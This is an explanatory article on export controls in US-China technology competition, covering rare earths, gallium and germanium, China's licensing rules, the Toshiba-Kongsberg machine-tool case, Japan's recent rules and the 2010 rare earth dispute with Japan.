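# Export controls on robots and critical raw materials in US-China technology competition

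## How an export control on materials or machines works

An export control is a government rule that limits what firms may sell, ship or teach to buyers abroad. Governments apply these controls to weapons and to dual-use items, which are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. In recent years the United States and China have used them against each other's industries. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, while China restricts drones, rare earths (17 metals, several of which go into strong magnets), and gallium and germanium (metals used in chips). On 30 November 2026 China announced a licence requirement for exporting legged robots, meaning robot dogs and humanoids.

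A control can reduce the buyer's output or slow the buyer's progress in a technology, and people often mistake evidence of one for evidence of the other. A car plant that shuts for a month because it has no magnets loses a month of output, but its engineers know as much as they did before. The seller also loses orders and perhaps customers. How much each side loses depends largely on which stage of production the control affects and how long the buyer needs to find another source.

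### From ore to robot

Rare earths are fairly common in the Earth's crust, but deposits rich enough to mine profitably are rare. A mining firm crushes and mills the ore, then concentrates the minerals that contain the metals. The next step, separation, is the hard one, because the 17 elements are so chemically similar that separating them into individual oxides takes elaborate processing. Refiners then turn the oxides into metal, and alloy makers combine the metal with iron and boron and grind the result to powder. A magnet maker presses and heats the powder into a solid block called a sintered magnet. Small additions of dysprosium or terbium, two of the scarcer heavy rare earths, keep the magnet strong at high temperatures.

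A strong magnet lets a small motor produce a lot of force. The motor goes into an actuator, the unit that moves a robot's limb, and a robot needs an actuator for each joint it drives. Magnets account for about 95% of world spending on rare earths, so a control on these metals mainly affects motors.

China's share of the rare earth magnet supply chain varies by step. In 2024 it accounted for 60% of world mining and 91% of refining of the magnet metals (neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium), according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. It also made 94% of all sintered permanent magnets, up from about half in 2005. Its refining share fell to 85% in 2025 as new projects started in the United States and output grew in Malaysia, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*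 (2026).

A country with a good rare earth mine can still depend on China. Chinese export licensing officials control its supply of oxide if its ore has to go to China for separation, and its supply of magnets if it has a refinery but no magnet plant.

Further down the supply chain, China's lead is harder to measure with a single number. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the country's supply chains for motors, sensors and batteries as world-leading, and cites an estimate that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much there as in the United States. China faces more competition in finished industrial robots. It installed 295,000 of them in 2024, more than all other countries combined, but only 57% came from Chinese factories. The share was just 31% in its car industry, where Japanese and European robot makers are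 long established.

The second chain runs from two minor metals to chips and sensors. Gallium occurs in tiny concentrations in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and producers recover it as a by-product of processing that ore. Other firms purify it and turn it into gallium arsenide or gallium nitride, which are used in certain high-performance chips, laser diodes and light detectors. China made 99% of the world's primary gallium in 2025 (Schnebele 2026, *Gallium*, US Geological Survey), and the United States has made none since 1987. A high gallium price alone is unlikely to persuade anyone to build an aluminium industry, so new supply has to come from plants that already process bauxite or zinc.

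Germanium comes mostly from zinc ores and some brown coal. It is used in optical fibre, infrared camera lenses, wafers for satellite solar cells and radiation detectors. China is also the largest producer of germanium, but the Geological Survey's *Germanium* (Tolcin, 2026) does not give its share of world output. Most producers do not publish their output, so precise percentages are somewhat suspect.

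### Bans, licences and lists

An export ban forbids sales outright, whether to one buyer, one country or everyone. On 3 December 2024, China's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* banned sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In November 2025, China suspended the gallium ban for a year.

An export licence is government permission for a particular sale, which officials can grant, delay or refuse. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) created two main kinds. A single-item licence covers one shipment of one item to one end user and lasts up to a year. A general licence covers repeated shipments to one or more end users for up to three years, but only exporters with a working compliance system, a record of past exports and fairly stable customers can apply for it. If a factory orders magnets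 every month, its supplier would have to apply twelve times a year for single-item licences, but only once every three years for a general licence.

An end-user list targets buyers instead of goods. The Chinese regulation has two such lists. Officials can put a foreign firm on a watchlist if it fails to cooperate with checks on where goods went, and exporters may then no longer use a general licence to supply it. Officials can put a firm on a control list if it breaks end-use promises or they judge it a danger to national security, and exporters then need special approval to sell it the dual-use items in question.

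An extraterritorial rule reaches foreign firms that sell foreign-made goods. Under Article 49 of the regulation, the Ministry of Commerce may require a firm outside China to follow Chinese rules when it sells a dual-use item that contains specified Chinese materials or that it made with specified Chinese technology. The ministry may also do this when a foreign firm transfers certain Chinese goods to another foreign buyer. The United States has a rule of this type for chips, and the rare-earth rules of October 2025 are China's largest attempt yet to apply one of its own.

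A licence requirement can have the same effect as a ban, though it is much milder on paper, because the regulation allows long delays. The ministry must decide within 45 working days, about nine weeks, but that period starts only when it accepts an application and pauses while officials consult experts, classify the item or inspect the exporter or end user. There is no time limit for buyers on the watchlist or for exports with a significant effect on national security, which need approval from the State Council (China's cabinet). Customs will not release goods without the licence. An exporter that wants to change the end user or end use has to apply again and stop shipping in the meantime.

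Delaying licences also lets a government restrict exports without the top-level approval and publicity that a ban involves. An exporter can ask officials to reconsider a refusal, but has nothing to contest while an application is pending. In April 2025 China began requiring licences to export seven heavy rare earths and magnets containing them, without banning any of these exports. Exports fell sharply, and some carmakers abroad cut or halted production before licences began to arrive.

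These powers rest on three texts. The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) came into force on 1 December 2020. The Congressional Research Service told the US Congress in *China Issues New Export Control Law and Related Policies* (2020) that the law met a longstanding Chinese aim of gathering powers scattered among ministries into one national framework. The State Council's 2024 regulation set out the procedure for dual-use items and replaced separate rules for nuclear, missile, biological and chemical goods. A single control list was published on 15 November 2024, with about 700 items according to *China's dual-use export control regulations*, a guide for exporters from Canada's Trade Commissioner Service.

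Officials can also control items that are not on the list. They can put an item under temporary control for two years and extend that twice, for up to six years in all. An exporter of any unlisted product must also apply for a licence if it knows, or the government tells it, that the sale may endanger national security. Once illegal sales reach 500,000 yuan (roughly $74,000), the fine for exporting without a licence is five to ten times their value.

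### What a control is for

A government may use an export control to slow a rival's technology, keep an item out of a rival's weapons, retaliate, or gain a concession in a negotiation. China's export control law covers more than one of these aims. Article 1 lists national security and non-proliferation (preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction), and Article 48 permits countermeasures against any country that harms China by "abusing export control measures". The December 2024 ban came one day after new American controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, which suggests it was retaliation.

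Outsiders often cannot tell which aim a control serves. When China widened its rare-earth controls in October 2025, Froman asked in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* whether Beijing meant to damage American prospects in AI, gain something it could trade away, or show that export controls give leverage over unrelated matters such as Taiwan. He left the question open. The aim determines how to judge whether a control worked. A control meant for bargaining succeeds once the other side makes a concession to have it lifted, even if the rival's technology never slowed down. A control meant to hold back technology has to stay in place for years.

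Keeping materials from a foreign military is difficult because much the same magnet can go into a missile fin or a washing machine, so the licensing office has to rely on what buyers declare about its use. The strictest remedy is to cut off every buyer in the country, which turns a narrow military control into a broad economic one.

### Dependence as leverage

The basic idea behind export controls is dependence, which the economist Albert Hirschman defined in 1945 as the share of a country's well-being that its trading partners have the power to take away. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020) adapts this definition to individual goods. Hirschman looked at a country's total trade with each partner, but for magnets or gallium that total is nearly useless because the sums are tiny. The number of suppliers and the quality of substitutes matter more. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* also offers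 an explanation for why firms become dependent. A company that buys from the cheapest supplier considers its own risk of a cut-off, but not most of the harm to the rest of the economy or the armed forces. It therefore holds less stock and pays for fewer alternative suppliers than its government would like.

Farrell and Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) shifted attention from pairs of countries to networks. Many global networks, such as those for payments and data, run through a few central nodes. A state with authority over a node can deny adversaries access, which they call the chokepoint effect, or collect information from whatever passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their cases were American, but China's licence system for magnets allows both. To get a licence, the Chinese exporter submits the contract, a technical description, and documents on who will use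 the goods and for what. Afterwards it reports their arrival, installation and use. Even if the ministry approved every application, it would learn in detail where foreign industry is vulnerable.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, turned these ideas into a formal economic model. A dominant country makes a demand of a foreign firm or government over which it has no legal authority. The target weighs the cost of the demand, *c*, against what it would lose by refusing. In simplified form, it complies if

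*c* ≤ *V*(with access) − *V*(without access),

where *V* is the value of its future business. The right-hand side is the ceiling on the dominant country's power over that target. What raises the ceiling is the ability to make a joint threat, so that defiance on one matter costs the target several relationships at once, say its chips as well as its banking. Inputs serve this purpose best when many firms use them, when they add a lot of value for the user and when substitutes are poor. Rare earths are among the authors' own examples.

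In the model's equilibrium, the targets comply, so the threatened cut-off does not happen. Real governments do cut supply, which suggests that the model leaves something out. The two sides may misjudge each other's costs, the controlling state may want to prove that it is willing to act, or it may not be bargaining at all.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) argues that a supplier country's power does not grow in proportion to its market share, but rises steeply as the country approaches control of the whole supply. If a supplier with 99% of the market stops selling, 1% remains for everyone else. If its share is 90%, 10% remains, which is ten times as much. Cutting a 50% share by the same nine points raises the remainder only from 50% to 59%. The paper concludes that importers could gain much of their security by diversifying modestly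 in a few key inputs, without splitting world trade into blocs.

### An invented shortage

The damage a control does to a given factory depends on a few quantities. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists the main ones besides market share: the cost of switching suppliers, the time it takes to approve a new supplier's product, the stock in hand and the time needed to build new capacity. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

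A factory needs 10 tonnes of magnets a month. It buys 9 from China and 1 elsewhere, and it holds 30 tonnes in stock. China introduces export licences and approves 40% of the usual trade, so its deliveries fall to 3.6 tonnes a month. The factory now receives 4.6 tonnes a month in total, 5.4 less than it needs. Its stock covers the shortfall for 30 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 5.6 months, during which production continues as normal. A new supplier outside China needs 24 months to start deliveries, so for the remaining 18 months or so the factory has only 46% of the magnets it needs. Over the two years, it goes without 5.4 × 24 − 30 = 99.6 tonnes.

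The same sum with other inputs shows what decides the outcome.

| Case | Monthly shortfall (tonnes) | Stock lasts (months) | Months on short supply | Magnets missing (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5.4 | 5.6 | 18.4 | 99.6 |
| Stock of 60 tonnes | 5.4 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 69.6 |
| New supplier in 12 months | 5.4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 34.8 |
| New supplier in 6 months | 5.4 | 5.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
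| New supplier in 36 months | 5.4 | 5.6 | 30.4 | 164.4 |
| Licences for 70% of trade | 2.7 | 11.1 | 12.9 | 34.8 |
| Complete ban | 9.0 | 3.3 | 20.7 | 186.0 |

The size of the factory's stock determines when the shortage begins, and the time it takes to find a new supplier determines when it ends. Doubling the stock adds 30 tonnes of magnets and reduces the shortfall by the same amount, once. Halving the wait for a new supplier reduces it by more than twice as much. To get through the full 24 months on stock alone, the factory would need about 130 tonnes, or thirteen months of normal use, and few manufacturers would tie up money in that much stock. Governments might, since the IEA estimates that a stockpile covering a year of exposed imports for all countries outside China combined would have a net running cost of about $200 million a year.

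The 36-month row shows why a control on machines or know-how can be worse than one on materials. Restricting magnets creates the monthly gap. Restricting the furnaces and presses that make magnets, or the engineers who can run them, lengthens the wait for a replacement. Buyers outside China already face delays of several years for some of this equipment. A country that controls both the magnets and the means of making them can open and close the gap at will while its customers remain unable to switch suppliers.

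The same calculation applies when licences are slow. Suppose the ministry eventually approves every application, but the first approvals take four months. At nine tonnes a month, the line needs 36 tonnes over that period, six more than the warehouse holds, so it stops. If the ministry had kept to its nine weeks, the line would have needed about 19 tonnes, and the stock would have covered it.

The example overstates the harm in one respect, since it gives the factory no way to use fewer magnets. According to the IEA, Japan cut its total rare-earth demand by 30% after the 2010 shock, though this took years of joint work between government and industry. If the invented factory could make the same cut at once, its need would drop to 7 tonnes, the gap to 2.4 and the missing tonnage to 27.6. The example understates the harm in another respect, since one missing grade of magnet can stop a product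 even when every other part is in stock.

### What the controller pays

Suppose the magnets cost $50 a kilogram, again an invented figure. The Chinese seller then loses $270,000 a month, or about $6.5 million over the two years. If each of the factory's products contains 2 kilograms of magnets and sells for $20,000, the missing 99.6 tonnes prevent it from building 49,800 products, worth nearly $1 billion in sales. Real sales of these materials are also small compared with the value of the products that need them, so a government loses little by giving them up. Rare earths make up around 40% of the cost of a permanent magnet but less than 1% of the value of a car, the IEA found, and US imports of gallium metal came to only about $15 million in 2025.

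The seller's larger loss may come after the control ends. Say the new supplier opens in month 24 and China lifts its control the same day, but the factory now buys only 4 tonnes a month from China instead of 9, to guard against another cutoff. The seller loses $250,000 a month from then on. After 26 months that exceeds everything it lost during the control, and after ten years it comes to $30 million.

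Customers driven away by export controls may well return. Running a refinery outside the dominant country costs around 50% more on average, by the IEA's estimate, and building one costs from 20% to more than 150% more. Once cheap Chinese supply returns, buyers have a strong reason to switch back, and the new plant may go bankrupt. While controls last, however, they raise prices abroad, which gives rivals a reason to build. In the spring of 2026, gallium, dysprosium and terbium sold in Europe for about five times the Chinese domestic price, though Chinese exporters with licences may keep some of that difference.

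Customers are showing early signs of leaving China's rare-earth refiners. China's share of refining fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025, and the IEA projects 70% by 2035 if planned projects open on schedule. The April 2025 controls cannot have caused all of this shift, because some of it began earlier. Beijing would lose little revenue, but the loss of leverage would be greater, because the share of supply outside its export licensing would double from 15% to 30%.

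## Western controls on machine tools and robots, from the Soviet Union to China

During the Cold War, Western governments restricted exports of the machines that shape precision parts, to hold back the Soviet armed forces. Successors to those rules now apply to China.

### Machine tools and CoCom

A milling machine cuts metal with a spinning tool. A simple one moves the tool along three straight axes (sideways, forward and back, and up and down). A five-axis machine can also tilt and turn the tool or the workpiece, so it can cut the twisted surface of a turbine blade or a ship's propeller in one setup. On a simpler machine, a worker has to unclamp the part and set it up again, which introduces errors. A computer controls all the movements at once. This is called numerical control. Industrial robots work on the same principle, with a controller coordinating several motors to move a tool along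 a programmed path. Fanuc of Japan is a leading maker of both robots and machine-tool controllers.

From 1950 the Western allies coordinated their limits on such goods through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which met in Paris. Its members were Japan and all the NATO countries except Iceland. They decided by consensus and rarely announced anything, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*. CoCom could not enforce its decisions. Each government applied them under its own laws, so a Soviet buyer needed to get past only one careless licensing office. In a September 1987 statement, President Reagan said that the West relied on having better weapons than the Soviet Union and that CoCom protected that lead (Reagan Library, 1987).

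According to the encyclopedia article *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*, the committee's European members complained that Washington used the system to delay their firms' deals while approving similar American ones. They pointed to President Carter's decision to let Sperry-Univac, an American computer maker, sell to the Soviet Union after its licence had been refused.

### The propeller mills

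The best-known breach of CoCom's rules began when Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections, sought machines for cutting large ship propellers. It found a seller in Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company 50.8% owned by Toshiba Corporation. King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case* describes how the firms got the goods past the Japanese and Norwegian governments. Toshiba Machine disguised four giant five-axis propeller mills, worth $10.7 million, as drilling machines. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the numerical controllers and labelled them as spare parts. Its representative told the Norwegian trade ministry that they were for less sophisticated machinery at a civilian plant in Leningrad.

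Along with the machines, the buyers received software for designing and making propellers. Kongsberg's specialists installed the computers in the Leningrad factory and signed a five-year service agreement, and all the machines were running by late 1984. The affair became a public scandal in 1987, and Toshiba Corporation commissioned a New York law firm to investigate its subsidiary. The firm's 45-page report described secretive meetings, stifled whistle-blowers and burned records, according to Time's *Beware Of Machines in Disguise*.

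American officials said the machines had made Soviet submarines harder to hear. Reagan spoke of a "serious diversion" of nine-axis milling machines and controllers to a Soviet programme for quieter submarines. According to Tech Monitor's summary, a New York Times investigation found that the equipment could cut propellers that were much quieter than those the Soviet Union was using. The Los Angeles Times wrote more cautiously in January 1988 that the machines "may have helped".

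The caution seems right. The investigation established what the machines could do, but a propeller is only one source of a submarine's noise, along with pumps, turbines and gearing. Any Soviet submarine that was already quiet before the machines began operating was quiet for other reasons. The Soviet Union certainly gained a way to make better propellers and several years of Western technical help, but not the ability to build such machines itself. The long service agreement suggests that it could not easily maintain them alone.

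The effort the Soviet Union put into the purchase also suggests that CoCom's limits had been working, since a country with good five-axis mills of its own would have had little need for disguised cargoes from two countries. The controls had apparently kept the technology out of Soviet hands for some years, until one deal, which Tech Monitor valued at less than $18 million, undid much of the benefit.

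Members of the US Congress proposed mandatory sanctions on the sellers, Toshiba and Kongsberg, along with compensation. Reagan replied that the problem went beyond two firms. A US government paper in the CIA's files argued that automatic sanctions would prevent the government from weighing the harm to the US economy and foreign relations. It instead supported the government's existing approach of helping Japan and Norway tighten their licensing. In January 1988, CoCom's members met at Washington's urgent request and agreed to tighten enforcement.

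### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the American debate of 2018

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on a common list of dual-use goods, and each government decides which sales to license. Unlike in CoCom, no member can veto another's sale. The list includes milling machines that coordinate five axes at once and exceed a set precision. The only robots it covers are specialised ones, such as those built to withstand radiation or handle explosives, so an ordinary factory robot needs no licence under the list.

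Members can change the list only by consensus, which is hard to reach with Russia as a member. TIMEWELL (2026), a Japanese firm that sells export-compliance software, described the consensus mechanism as effectively paralysed. New controls therefore increasingly come from single governments or small groups, and they do not always match. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau admitted these differences in its report for 2025, especially on chipmaking equipment.

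In November 2018 the Trump administration asked for public comment on controlling a broad set of "emerging" technologies, including robotics and AI. Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research* reports that companies and universities objected. American rules treat sharing controlled technical information with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, so a company needs a licence, which can take months to get. Academic research is generally exempt, but research that a company pays for may not be. Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, said that leading universities refuse controlled work because they want all their students to be able to take part. If robotics became a controlled field, those universities would have to turn down industry funding or exclude foreign students from the research.

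Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security defended controls on technologies that were hard to copy and in which the United States already led. Robotics does not fit that test well, because most of the parts China has trouble making come from Japan, Germany and Switzerland. More than six years later, in February 2025, Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, was still urging Washington to control exports of robot actuators. In August 2026 the White House included robotics in an updated list of critical technologies, but the list sets priorities for research and protection and does not restrict sales.

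### Japan's rules of 2025 and 2026

Japan matters more than the United States in controlling machine tool exports because it accounts for over 40% of world exports of high-end five-axis machines. It also tightened its rules twice in a year, though much of the Chinese press misreported how.

Japan widened its controls on weapons-related exports on 9 October 2025. Until then, they had mostly covered goods on its control list. *補完的輸出規制の見直しについて* (2025), a briefing by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, explains the new rule. A firm that exports an unlisted general-purpose item, such as an ordinary machine tool, must apply for a licence if it judges that the buyer is likely to use the item to develop conventional weapons. The ministry cited the spread of dual-use technology and renewed security concerns about states.

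The second change came on 16 August 2026, and accounts of it conflict. *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a Shenzhen city trade office, 深圳市商务发展促进中心, reported that Japan had put high-end five-axis machines, their key parts and software updates under case-by-case licensing, and that approval would take 45 to 180 days, up from about 15. *日本嚴控五軸機床軟硬體出口 衝擊大陸航空、半導體、軍工等精密製造* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, added that officials might refuse more than 80% of applications in aerospace, arms and semiconductors.

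The Japanese evidence points to a different and much milder rule. Using the ministry's table of amendments, Hamamoto (2026), in *Japan Adds Permanent Magnets, Perovskite Solar Cells and Six More Items*, found that the August change added eight technologies to a reporting scheme. None of them is a five-axis machine tool. The scheme covers the know-how for designing or making certain products, which now include permanent magnets, but not goods.

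Other signs also suggest that the machine-tool rule was a rumour. *学者称日本精工制造不容小觑 管制加剧技术竞争* (2026), on the Chinese news site 中华网, described it as in force on 11 August, five days before it was supposed to start. The Shenzhen bulletin also reported as fact a new Japanese control on chipmaking equipment, supposedly in force since 1 August. DISCO (2026), a Japanese maker of such equipment, had already told customers that it could find no official notice of the control and believed the story had no factual basis. Most likely, somebody attached an invented licence rule to the date of a real one.

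Under the scheme, a Japanese company must file a one-page report before it signs a contract to transfer a listed technology to any country outside a group of 27, most of them in Europe. The ministry then discusses the risks with the company and normally decides within 30 days whether to require a licence. Failing to report carries up to six months in prison or a fine of 500,000 yen, while transferring controlled technology without a licence carries up to seven years in prison. Hamamoto quotes the ministry as saying that it does not aim to stop transfers. A joint venture in China may have to wait a month for drawings, but the rules for selling milling machines to Chinese factories are the same as in July.

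A real ban would be expensive for Japan. China takes about 32% of Japan's machine-tool exports, according to *日本は「工作機械カード」で中国を抑え込めるのか？* (2026), a commentary in the Japanese edition of People's Daily (人民網日本語版). The newspaper wants to convince Japanese readers that controls would backfire, but the size of the Chinese market explains why Tokyo might prefer a paperwork rule to an embargo.

Japan also eased its licensing in 2025 by making bulk licences available for machine tools sold to certain countries if the tools carry a device that detects relocation (METI, *外為法の安全保障貿易管理に係る改正（規制の合理化・適正化）*, 2025). The commentator Liu Ge complained that some Chinese factories had merely moved a Japanese machine or adjusted a setting when the maker locked it remotely and charged a high fee to unlock it. Such a lock would have made the Leningrad mills much less useful to a buyer who had lied about their destination.

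### The foreign parts in Chinese machines and robots

China has replaced some kinds of foreign equipment much more than others. The Taiwanese report put the Chinese-made share of complete five-axis machine tools at 59.5% in August 2026. Chinese controllers had only 30% to 38.7% of their market, and Fanuc, Mitsubishi and Siemens dominated the rest. Chinese makers can build mid-range machines but still rely heavily on Japan for machines accurate to about 0.003 millimetres.

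Foreign firms also lead in harmonic reducers and planetary roller screws, two parts used in robot joints, according to *The PRC's Robotics Industry* (Cheung 2025), an edited version of Cheung's testimony to a US congressional commission. An electric motor spins too fast and with too little force to move a limb directly, so most joints need a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for force. Arms, wrists and hands often use a harmonic reducer, which is light and precise because a thin flexible gear bends as it turns inside a rigid one. Tesla's Optimus humanoid has 14 of them. Joints that push in a straight line, such as those in a thigh, may use a planetary roller screw, which turns rotation into linear motion and withstands heavy loads.

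| Part | Leading foreign makers | Chinese position | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-axis machine controllers | Fanuc, Mitsubishi, Siemens | 30% to 38.7% of the home market | 2026 |
| Harmonic reducers | Harmonic Drive Systems (80% of the world market) | One firm, Green Harmonic, has about 26% of the home market | 2025 |
| Planetary roller screws | Rollvis, GSA, Ewellix, Rexroth | About 10% of the home market | 2022 |
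| Six-axis force sensors | ATI | Behind in sensitivity and resistance to overload | 2025 |
| Frameless motors | Kollmorgen, TQ RoboDrive, Moog | Growing in collaborative robots, weak in surgical ones | 2025 |

The figure for roller screws is old, and Chinese firms have probably gained ground since. These numbers also seem to contradict the view, quoted in the last section, that China's supply chains for motors and sensors lead the world. Both can be true if China leads on volume and price while foreign firms still supply the most demanding uses. For example, a cheaper reducer that wears out sooner is good enough for a warehouse robot but not for a surgical one.

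Roller screws are another example of how a control on one machine can affect a whole industry. Making one takes dozens of steps, including turning, heat treatment and grinding. Cheung attributes China's lag in roller screws partly to the specialised equipment, which has historically come from abroad. If Japan and Germany refused to sell the best machines, Chinese firms could still make their current screws, but they would take longer to match the Swiss ones.

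Newer export controls are a weak explanation for China's push to replace these parts, because the push began before them. The government's "Made in China 2025" plan named robots and high-end machine tools as priorities in 2015. That same year Gree, a Chinese company best known for air conditioners, began investing in factory equipment, and it has since spent more than 6 billion yuan (nearly $900 million). Its chair, Dong Mingzhu, still says its machines cannot fully replace the best Japanese ones. Older Wassenaar limits may have contributed to the push, but China's desire to move up from low-cost manufacturing was reason enough.

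People's Daily argues that technology blockades only speed up Chinese self-reliance. It cites figures from the German machine-tool builders' association showing that China overtook Germany as the largest exporter, with 21.6% of world exports to Germany's 16.7%. But export value measures sales, and a country can sell many ordinary machines without matching the best. The newspaper acknowledges that a gap remains at the high end.

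The argument is more convincing for controllers. Chinese industry insiders told the Taiwanese outlet that domestic firms could already make the restricted parts, but that their controllers lacked data from real use. Foreign controllers draw on decades of records of how different metals and tools behave. As long as a Chinese factory can buy from Fanuc or Siemens, it has little reason to use a worse local controller while the maker improves it. An embargo would force factories to use local controllers, giving the makers the customers they need to catch up.

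## Rare earths and Japan, 2010 and 2026

Japan depends on China for metals that its factories struggle to replace, and it supplies China with machine tools that are also hard to replace. China has restricted exports of those metals to Japan during two political disputes. In September 2010 the Chinese government denied restricting exports, and the worst delays ended within two months. In January 2026 it announced its restrictions, and they were still in force that November.

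### The collision and the halt in shipments

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near uninhabited islands in the East China Sea. Japan controls the islands and calls them the Senkaku, while China claims them as the Diaoyu. The coast guard arrested the trawler's captain, and on 19 September Japan extended his detention. China broke off ministerial exchanges, discouraged tourism to Japan and detained four Japanese nationals. From 21 September, Japanese companies reported that rare earth shipments from China had stopped.

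*Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*, by Wang, Cook and Teixeira, gives a day-by-day account of what followed. An executive at a rare earth manufacturer in China told a Japanese newspaper that customs officials had ordered a stop to exports until the 29th. In a Japanese government survey in late September, all 31 firms that dealt in rare earths reported obstacles. Japan released the captain on 25 September. Customs offices began clearing some cargoes several days later, but traders reported delays until mid-November, including on some shipments to the United States and Europe. China never announced the halt, and the Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* called it an "informal" embargo ordered by Chinese customs officials.

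Japan released the captain four days after the halt began, and critics there accused Prime Minister Naoto Kan of giving in to pressure. If the release was China's aim, China achieved it, but the halt was one of several measures and its contribution is unknown. Japan did not give up its claim to the islands.

### Whether there was an embargo

Some later writers doubt that China imposed an embargo at all. *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?*, a 2013 article in the East Asia Forum, questioned the embargo account, which had by then become a standard example of Chinese economic pressure. China's commerce minister, Chen Deming, had suggested on television on 26 September 2010 that exporters might be holding back goods out of patriotism.

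The doubters' better argument is that firms that had nearly used up their export quotas would have shipped less in September regardless of the collision. The French think tank Ifri raised this possibility the same month. China limited the tonnage of rare earths that firms could export each year, and in July 2010, two months before the collision, it cut the limit for the second half of the year by 72%, citing illegal mining and pollution. *Case study Rare earth elements* puts the total quota at 50,145 tonnes for 2009 and 30,258 tonnes for 2010, a fall of 40%. The doubters also point to monthly trade figures that show no clear break in Japan's imports.

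Wang and colleagues reply that industry observers at the time did not expect exporters to run out of quota before late October, and that traders reported pressure even on firms with plenty of quota left. Monthly figures are also too coarse to settle the matter, because they combine cheap and expensive metals, and rising prices can hide a fall in tonnage. In late 2012 an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledged that China had in fact stopped shipments.

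The evidence favours a real but short and informal halt. The trade figures cannot rule out a stoppage of a week or two, but they suggest that Japan lost little material in those weeks. The halt was probably improvised. Japan and China had been negotiating over the quotas only weeks earlier, so Chinese officials already knew how much the metals mattered to Tokyo.

### The price spike and the WTO case

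The larger shock was a price rise over the following year that affected every foreign buyer. Cerium, a common rare earth used to polish glass, rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to Human Progress. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger et al., 2025) puts the increase at tenfold for terbium and europium and 45-fold for cerium.

The price of one of the cheapest and most abundant rare earths rose the most, probably because the quota limited tonnage. An exporter with a limited allowance earns far more by filling it with dysprosium than with cerium, so the cheap metals became the hardest to get abroad.

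The spike had other causes besides the quota. Exporters had used only about half of their allowance in 2009, a recession year, so the reduced quota for 2010 was still larger than their 2009 exports. China then raised export taxes on some products in January 2011 and set quotas on rare earth alloys that May. It also tightened production, and world supply fell by about 30,000 tonnes. Some companies abroad refused to sell their stocks because they feared they could not replace them.

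Prices peaked in the second half of 2011 and then declined. In *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions*, Gholz and Hughes (2021) use the episode to test how sanctions work. They chose it because it looked like a best case for the country imposing sanctions, since China had a near-monopoly over a material that Japan badly needed. They traced how a cut-off is supposed to hurt a target and change its behaviour, and found that buyers and sellers kept adjusting in ways that reduced the harm to Japan.

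In his Financial Times column *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*, Beattie (2015) also credited the market, and added that Chinese companies had undermined their own government's quotas with the tricks they normally used to get around foreign trade barriers. Alfaro and colleagues give more weight to official policy, attributing the fall in prices mainly to China relaxing its restrictions and to users needing less, and only slightly to new mines. Both accounts may be right about different years. The quotas lasted until 2015, so their removal cannot have started a decline that began in 2011.

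In March 2012 the United States, joined by Japan, the European Union and Canada, brought a complaint against China's rare earth export quotas to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid such quotas. China invoked an exception for conserving natural resources that can run out, which is meant for countries that also restrain their own producers or consumers. In 2014 the WTO ruled against China, finding that the quotas served its industrial policy. The ruling led China to replace the quotas with export licences in 2015, which removed the numerical limit but left officials with power over each shipment. China also replaced its export tax with a resource tax based on value.

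### What the shock did to technology outside China

Alfaro and colleagues also studied whether the shortage held back the industries that used the metals. They first measured how exposed each industry was:

exposure of industry *s* = Σ (*r* × *k*), summed over the rare earth elements.

Here *r* is the amount of an element that the industry needs, directly and through its suppliers, and *k* is a score from 0 to 100 for how hard that element is to replace. The amounts come from a US Geological Survey study of the rare earths in finished products, combined with a table of what American industries buy from one another. Experts based the replacement scores on the technology of 2008, so the shock could not have influenced them. Dysprosium is among the hardest to replace and samarium among the easiest, so an industry that uses dysprosium in motors counts as more exposed than one that uses the same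 value of samarium.

Next they collected about 30,000 patents that mention rare earths. An AI model, GPT-4, assigned each patent to an industry and picked out the ones that help firms use rare earths more efficiently or do without them. The main comparison, in simplified form, is

patents = *β* × (exposure × after 2010) + controls,

where "after 2010" is 0 for the years from 2002 to 2009 and 1 for those from 2010 to 2018. The controls include an industry's overall patenting, its subsidies and demand in its main export markets. Patents in more and less exposed industries had grown at similar rates before 2010. A positive *β* therefore means that the exposed industries pulled ahead once the metals became scarce.

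Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to rare earths than average had 7.4% more patents related to them after 2010. Its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, mostly because it sold larger quantities. The export effect was about twice as strong in Japan as in the non-Chinese sample as a whole, and too small to distinguish from zero in the United States. In China, where firms still had plenty of rare earths, neither patents nor exports showed a significant effect. In one of the patents, the South Korean company Daesung Electric redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare earth magnet, citing the rise in prices.

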